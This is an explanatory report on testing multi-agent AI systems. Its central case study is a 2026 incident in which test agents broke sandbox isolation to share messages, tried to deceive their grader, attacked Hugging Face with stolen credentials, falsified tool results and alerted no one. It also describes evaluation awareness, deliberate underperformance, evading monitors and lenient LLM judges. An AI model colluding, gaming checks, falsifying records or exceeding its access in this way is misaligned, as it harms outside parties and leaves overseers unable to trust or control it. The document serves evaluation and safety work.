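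At first the agents shared one machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the runs of that size had to stop or restart because memory, storage or processing power ran out. The team of 1,000 agents therefore ran on separate virtual machines and shared its work in a different way. Results from the 100-agent runs could not simply carry over to the larger team, because those runs had tested a different system.

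Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based computer game, which is harder work to divide. Larger groups merged a smaller share of the changes their members proposed, and the fall was steepest with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, those two models proposed 876 and 980 changes and left most unfinished. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and finished most of its changes. All the games were bad, so a high completion rate was weak evidence of quality.

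Groups can also have abilities that tests of individuals miss. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects while sharing a forum, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. When the agents ran on Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, with 12 in common. The group used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. For the code that both methods covered, the cost per flaw was similar. Because each method found flaws that the other missed, a developer would have needed both tests to learn what the model could do to these projects.

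Comparable accounts from other developers are scarce. The main one is Microsoft's marketplace, which involves competing businesses rather than a team. Anderson searched system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, for multi-agent tests and found only Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests of Claude Opus 5. The best-known evidence about a large group of OpenAI's agents comes from a 2026 incident among supposedly isolated agents, not from a planned test of a team. The next section describes that incident.

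### Partial remedies

The cheapest remedy is to test smaller populations and extrapolate, for example by running groups of 10, 20 and 40 agents to predict what 200 will do. This assumes that nothing changes abruptly between the largest test and the actual size. The assumption is reasonable for quantities that testers can calculate, such as requests per second, because they can work out when a service will run out of capacity. It is much weaker for conventions and opinions. Flint and colleagues developed a theory that predicts the behaviour of very large populations, but it covers only identical agents that meet at random and choose between two words.

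Another way to save money is to replace most of the agents with cheaper ones. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each possible memory, then ran the simulation from this table without the model. The results closely matched those from the model in direct comparisons. The method works because the agents are simple. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five encounters has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible full memories. With ten words, it has 10 billion. Nobody could list every possible memory of an agent that reads emails.

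A smaller language model avoids this problem, but testers then have to assume that agents that behave alike alone will also behave alike in a group, which is not always true. Flint and colleagues found that four models had nearly the same individual tendency when choosing between "her" and "his", yet populations of agents based on two of the models settled on "her" and populations based on the other two settled on "his". Anthropic found a similar split. Single agents given all the facts needed for a decision chose correctly close to 100% of the time. When each of four agents had only some of the facts, groups based on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups based on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time.

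Shared test environments let organisations try out their agents together before they meet in use. Microsoft has published its marketplace for anyone to use. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four environments in which agents serve different people but share something, such as a budget or a group food order. They released three as a benchmark called MAMUBench. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four environments, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, and some teams stalled as they grew.

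Such environments also let researchers compare solutions. Blocking agents from placing an order until they had read their messages fixed more failed food orders than retrying did, while a team leader and clear priorities helped when agents shared a budget. However, the agents in the test could differ from those the system will encounter after deployment. A company may submit a more polite version of its negotiating agent to the shared test than the one it deploys, and a fraudster won't submit one.

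An organisation can also limit the size of its populations. A thousand agents in one group form 499,500 pairs, but 20 separate groups of 50 form only 24,500 in total. Smaller groups are also practical to test at full size, and a malicious instruction can reach fewer agents. These benefits depend on the groups staying separate, but agents may create helpers that nobody counted or find each other through a shared folder. Even unconnected groups can fail on the same day if they use the same model and meet the same unusual case.

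Of the remedies, gradual growth relies least on prediction. Reid and colleagues recommend staged testing, which an organisation can also apply to the number of agents. The insurer might increase its agents from 10 to 20, 40, 80 and then 160, waiting at each size until it has seen enough claims, delays and disagreements to compare with the previous size. Each stage then tests the system with real agents, customers and outside counterparts.

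But this assumes that trouble builds slowly enough to notice and that returning to the previous size will fix it. De Marzo and colleagues found that populations can change their opinion abruptly and keep the new one after the agents that caused the change have left. If something similar happened at 160 agents, switching off 80 of them might leave the other 80 just as wrong. The insurer should therefore save the agents' memory and shared files before each increase, and check in a sandbox that restoring them brings back the earlier behaviour.

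## Can test results be trusted when the agents can influence the test?

Testers can trust their results only as far as they control the test. If agents can communicate when they are supposed to be separated, reach the program that grades them or change the record of what they did, testers learn little from a good score about how the agents would behave after deployment. Agents tried all three in July 2026, when a cybersecurity test at OpenAI turned into an attack on another company. Even a well-controlled test is weaker evidence of safety if the agents recognise it as a test.

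### A test that became an attack

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. The agent proves that it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Most of the agents in the later attack used an internal research model trained to be very persistent. About 5% used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

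Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, without internet access, but they could all reach the same internal service for installing software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff and one staff member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The report describes how an agent with an impossible task used the shared service to leave a request for help, which other agents found and began to answer. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

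Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. However, they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected a grader to check whether they had used the specified weakness. Hundreds of agents therefore started looking for ways to deceive the grader or find out how it worked. Some thought they might find clues at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 agents joined an attack on the company, using previously unknown security flaws and login details that other people had left exposed online. They obtained private data and source code.

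None of this could have improved their scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the grader never checked how an agent obtained its flag.

The agents' reasoning traces show that many recognised the attack as outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone.

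OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, which it describes in a separate technical report. In late May, during training, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages. On 27 June an alert led staff to an earlier message board, but they decided the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July they discovered agents had gained administrator rights over the software service. They rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages, and restarted the tests two days later. By 8 July agents had a new message board. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

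### How much the investigation could establish

METR's investigation has important limits. OpenAI let METR examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training, their later break-in to OpenAI's own research systems, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free model credits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects it missed other errors and can't rule out that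 the analysis agents were deliberately misleading.

The transcripts were also missing some activity. To measure how much, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely author of another six. However, many transcripts had gaps, partly because sandboxes had reset, so METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. Agents also shared some files outside the message board.

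At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool results that agents had falsified. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials of the method. But its search missed at least one agent known to have falsified results, and more skilful changes would be harder to find. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. Both findings could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

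The incident is also a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary products would attack other systems. In preliminary experiments afterward, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and instructions.

### Four conditions for a sound test

The incident suggests four things testers should check before they trust a score, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

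| Condition | What the incident shows directly | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Runs are isolated from each other | Agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared service | Better isolation would have prevented the attack |
| Every task can be solved | 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved | Agents with solvable tasks would have stayed within the rules |
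| Agents can't influence the grading | Agents worked for days to deceive the grader, without finding a general method | More capable agents would succeed |
| Agents can't change the records | Agents falsified some tool results on a small scale | Agents could use the same method to hide serious misconduct |

A test of a multi-agent system has to let agents communicate within a run but not between runs. Testers should list everything that two runs share, such as software stores, caches and file servers. They can then put red-team agents in separate runs and ask them to pass each other a harmless word. If any succeed, there is a security problem, and also a statistical one because the runs are no longer independent. Suppose an insurer carries out 300 runs at once and agents in all of them share notes. If the correlation between any two runs is 0.2, the 300 runs provide only about as much evidence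 as 5 independent runs, according to the correction in the section on staged testing.

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. This doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the misconduct. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, and agents also joined the message board more often when they had a larger budget for reasoning. Still, the link is strong enough to justify checking that every task can be solved.

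Testers should check that each task can be solved in the agents' own sandbox by running a known solution with exactly the tools and access the agents will have. In May, for example, an agent in training left a note asking for a file that its task required but that it couldn't reach. The task was presumably solvable with the file. Testers can also include some impossible tasks on purpose, such as an insurance claim whose policy is missing from the database, provided that the correct response is to stop and report the problem. OpenAI now plans to reward its models in training for responding this way.

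OpenAI's grader would have accepted a flag that an agent had worked out by cheating, which is the opposite of the weakness the agents feared. A perfect score could therefore have come from agents that never broke into anything. Checking the final result was not enough, just as it wasn't for the airline agent that charged the wrong customer. The grader should also run outside the agents' sandbox and start only after they have stopped. Testers can't assume that an agent will protect its own score, because some agents gave up their chance of passing to gather information about the grader for the others.

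Each altered transcript contained a result that the tool had never produced. Comparing transcripts with records kept outside the agents' reach, as the section on logging recommends, should expose such changes. Testers should also make the same comparison for a sample of successful runs, since agents have the most incentive to falsify those.

A test also needs someone with the authority to stop it and a rule for when to do so. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before this rule, staff saw the message board on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI's monitors for reasoning traces were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

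### When agents know they are being tested

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. This was already common in 2025. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often knew when it was being tested. The problem has since become harder to ignore because newer models score almost perfectly on some safety tests and also show more evaluation awareness.

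OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests the company built after the Hugging Face incident. In one, testers gave agents the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag, which a well-behaved agent should leave alone, in the surrounding test software. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the second flag in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. In another test, agents found a message board with instructions to act improperly. Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time and Astra 0%.

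These are large improvements, but OpenAI warns that finding no failures doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, was more sceptical. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found signs that Astra knew it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. According to the AI publication Transformer, Apollo concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may recognise tests more often than its traces show.

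The same difficulty affects another of OpenAI's comparisons. In a sample of Sol's reasoning traces from the ExploitGym test, 43% contained speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them, compared with under 4% of Astra's. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which could account for part of the difference, although Astra may well consider other agents less often too.

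A good result is weaker evidence when agents know they are being tested, because they can behave well just for the test. Suppose the insurer's agents always follow the rules when they recognise a test. Only the runs they don't recognise as tests then provide evidence about ordinary work. If they recognise 41% of 300 clean runs, 177 runs count, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.7%. If they recognise 90%, only 30 runs count and the bound is about 10%. If they recognise every run, the test provides no evidence about how they behave when they think they aren't being tested.

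Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that agents recognise tests at random. The tests with the strongest temptations are often the least realistic, so agents may recognise exactly the runs that matter most. In a group, it may also be enough for one agent to recognise the test and tell the others. If each of five agents independently had a 41% chance of recognising a test, at least one would recognise it 93% of the time.

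A bad result is easier to trust than a good one. In a test where agents met warnings such as a refusal of access, Astra tried to get around the warning in 19% of runs. If it didn't know this was a test, the result reflects its usual behaviour, and if it did know, it broke the rule anyway. However, an agent may break a rule only because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Testers should check the reasoning traces for this rather than assume it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, knew that they were in a test but also that the company's systems were real.

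A low score is reassuring in a test of dangerous abilities, but an agent that recognises the test could fail on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors.

No available method removes the problem, but testers can reduce it by making tests more like ordinary work. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with Astra in place of the earlier model. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is probably better evidence than the planted flag because the tasks came from actual use. However, the monitor that flagged misbehaviour relied on Astra's reasoning traces. The insurer could likewise test with past claims, including their typing errors and irrelevant attachments. It should report how often the agents mentioned a test and compare their behaviour in those runs with the rest.

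### How LLM judges go wrong

People can't grade thousands of long runs, so testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the behaviour of other models. METR's analysis agents did this kind of work and made mistakes that other LLM judges could also make.

Some of the mistakes came from leniency. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

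The wording of the criteria also had a large effect. With a strict definition, METR's classifier found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with grading. Anyone who reports such a rate should therefore publish the classifier's instructions.

A judge may share the blind spots of the agents it grades, even if its model comes from a different company, as the section on joint failures explained. Judges favouring their own model's work seems to be a smaller problem, at least in recent models. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models give transcripts higher grades when told that Claude wrote them. Haiku 4.5 did so measurably, but for Mythos Preview and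 Opus 4.6 the difference was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. This test only measures the effect of the label, so a judge that shows no such bias could still misread the same receipt as the agents it grades.

Finally, agents can exploit a judge's criteria. If the insurer's judge gives credit whenever an agent writes that it has checked the receipt, agents can earn credit without checking. OpenAI found that models in the incident sometimes produced output meant to mislead their graders. A judge should therefore treat everything in a transcript as unverified and compare it with the tools' own records.

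### Checking a judge against people

To find out how far to trust a judge, testers can try it on runs that people have already graded and measure the share of failures it catches and the share of good runs it wrongly flags. Overall accuracy is misleading when failures are rare, because if 1% of runs fail, a judge that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

Suppose the insurer's judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs, and 1% of runs fail. In 10,000 runs, the results would be:

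| | Judge flags the run | Judge passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. In general, the share is

sp / [sp + f(1 − p)],

where p is the failure rate, s is the share of failures caught and f is the share of good runs wrongly flagged. With a failure rate of 20%, the same judge would be right in about 82% of its alarms. A judge that looks excellent on a collection of difficult cases can therefore produce mostly false alarms in ordinary work.

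The judge would also flag 5.85% of runs, almost six times the true failure rate. Testers can correct for this with the formula p = (q − f)/(s − f), where p is the true failure rate, q is the share of all runs flagged, s is the share of failed runs flagged, and f is the share of good runs wrongly flagged. Here that gives (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of f. If the judge flags 10 of 200 runs that people have graded as good, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 2.7% to 9%. The true failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 3.6%, which is too wide a range to check against a limit of 1%.

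The insurer could calibrate its judge in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of runs and have two people grade each one without seeing the judge's verdict. Where they disagree, a third person decides.
2. Add runs with known failures, because 1,000 random runs would contain only about 10. Some should be failures from earlier tests or actual use, since planted errors may be easier to spot.
3. Calculate both rates separately for each serious type of failure. A judge might catch nearly every wrong payment but few privacy leaks.
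4. Repeat the exercise when the judge's model or instructions change, and when the agents change enough to fail in new ways.

People should then check the 585 runs that the judge flagged. This is much less work than reading all 10,000, but it leaves the 10 failures that the judge missed. A random check of 300 passed runs would miss all 10 about 73% of the time, so finding no failures in that check doesn't show that the judge caught every failure.

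A second judge can reduce false alarms. If it had the same two rates as the first, made errors independently, and a run was flagged only when both judges agreed, about 77% of alarms would be right, but the pair would catch only 81% of failures. If both judges wrongly flagged the same good runs, the second would not reduce false alarms. The insurer can check how often their errors overlap by running both judges on the cases that people have graded.

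### What independent evaluators need

A company that tests its own agents has reasons to prefer a good result and may overlook problems it has grown used to. An outside evaluator can help with both, but only with enough access. METR's three visits to OpenAI show how much difference access makes.

On the first visit, METR worked mainly with transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and it could not draw confident conclusions. After the second, it estimated that its roughly 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at about 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts found through a simple search that METR could check. METR first discovered on this visit that agents had successfully falsified tool results. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, it would have missed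 this finding, which was one of its most important.

Besides access to records, METR needed complete reasoning traces, conversations with nine OpenAI researchers and enough computing capacity to analyse the data. It didn't get access to the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun the agents under changed conditions, for example with solvable tasks, to test their explanation of what had happened.

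Independence also depends on the terms of the investigation. OpenAI chose the questions together with METR and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and it reported no such removals beyond those marked in the text. The investigators acknowledge that their wish to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

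An insurer doesn't need an investigation on this scale. METR's credits came to about $300 per transcript of several million tokens, and the transcript of a claim handled in 40 steps is far shorter. But the outside tester still needs the exact system the insurer plans to deploy, complete logs, and test cases that the developers have never seen. The tester should choose which runs to examine and be free to tell the insurer's board about any access the developers refused.

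Access to the agents doesn't solve evaluation awareness, as Apollo found with Astra. An insurer can offer thousands of real past claims, which a specialist evaluator usually lacks. With customers' personal details replaced by realistic substitutes, the tester could use these claims as test cases, which agents should find much harder to distinguish from ordinary work.
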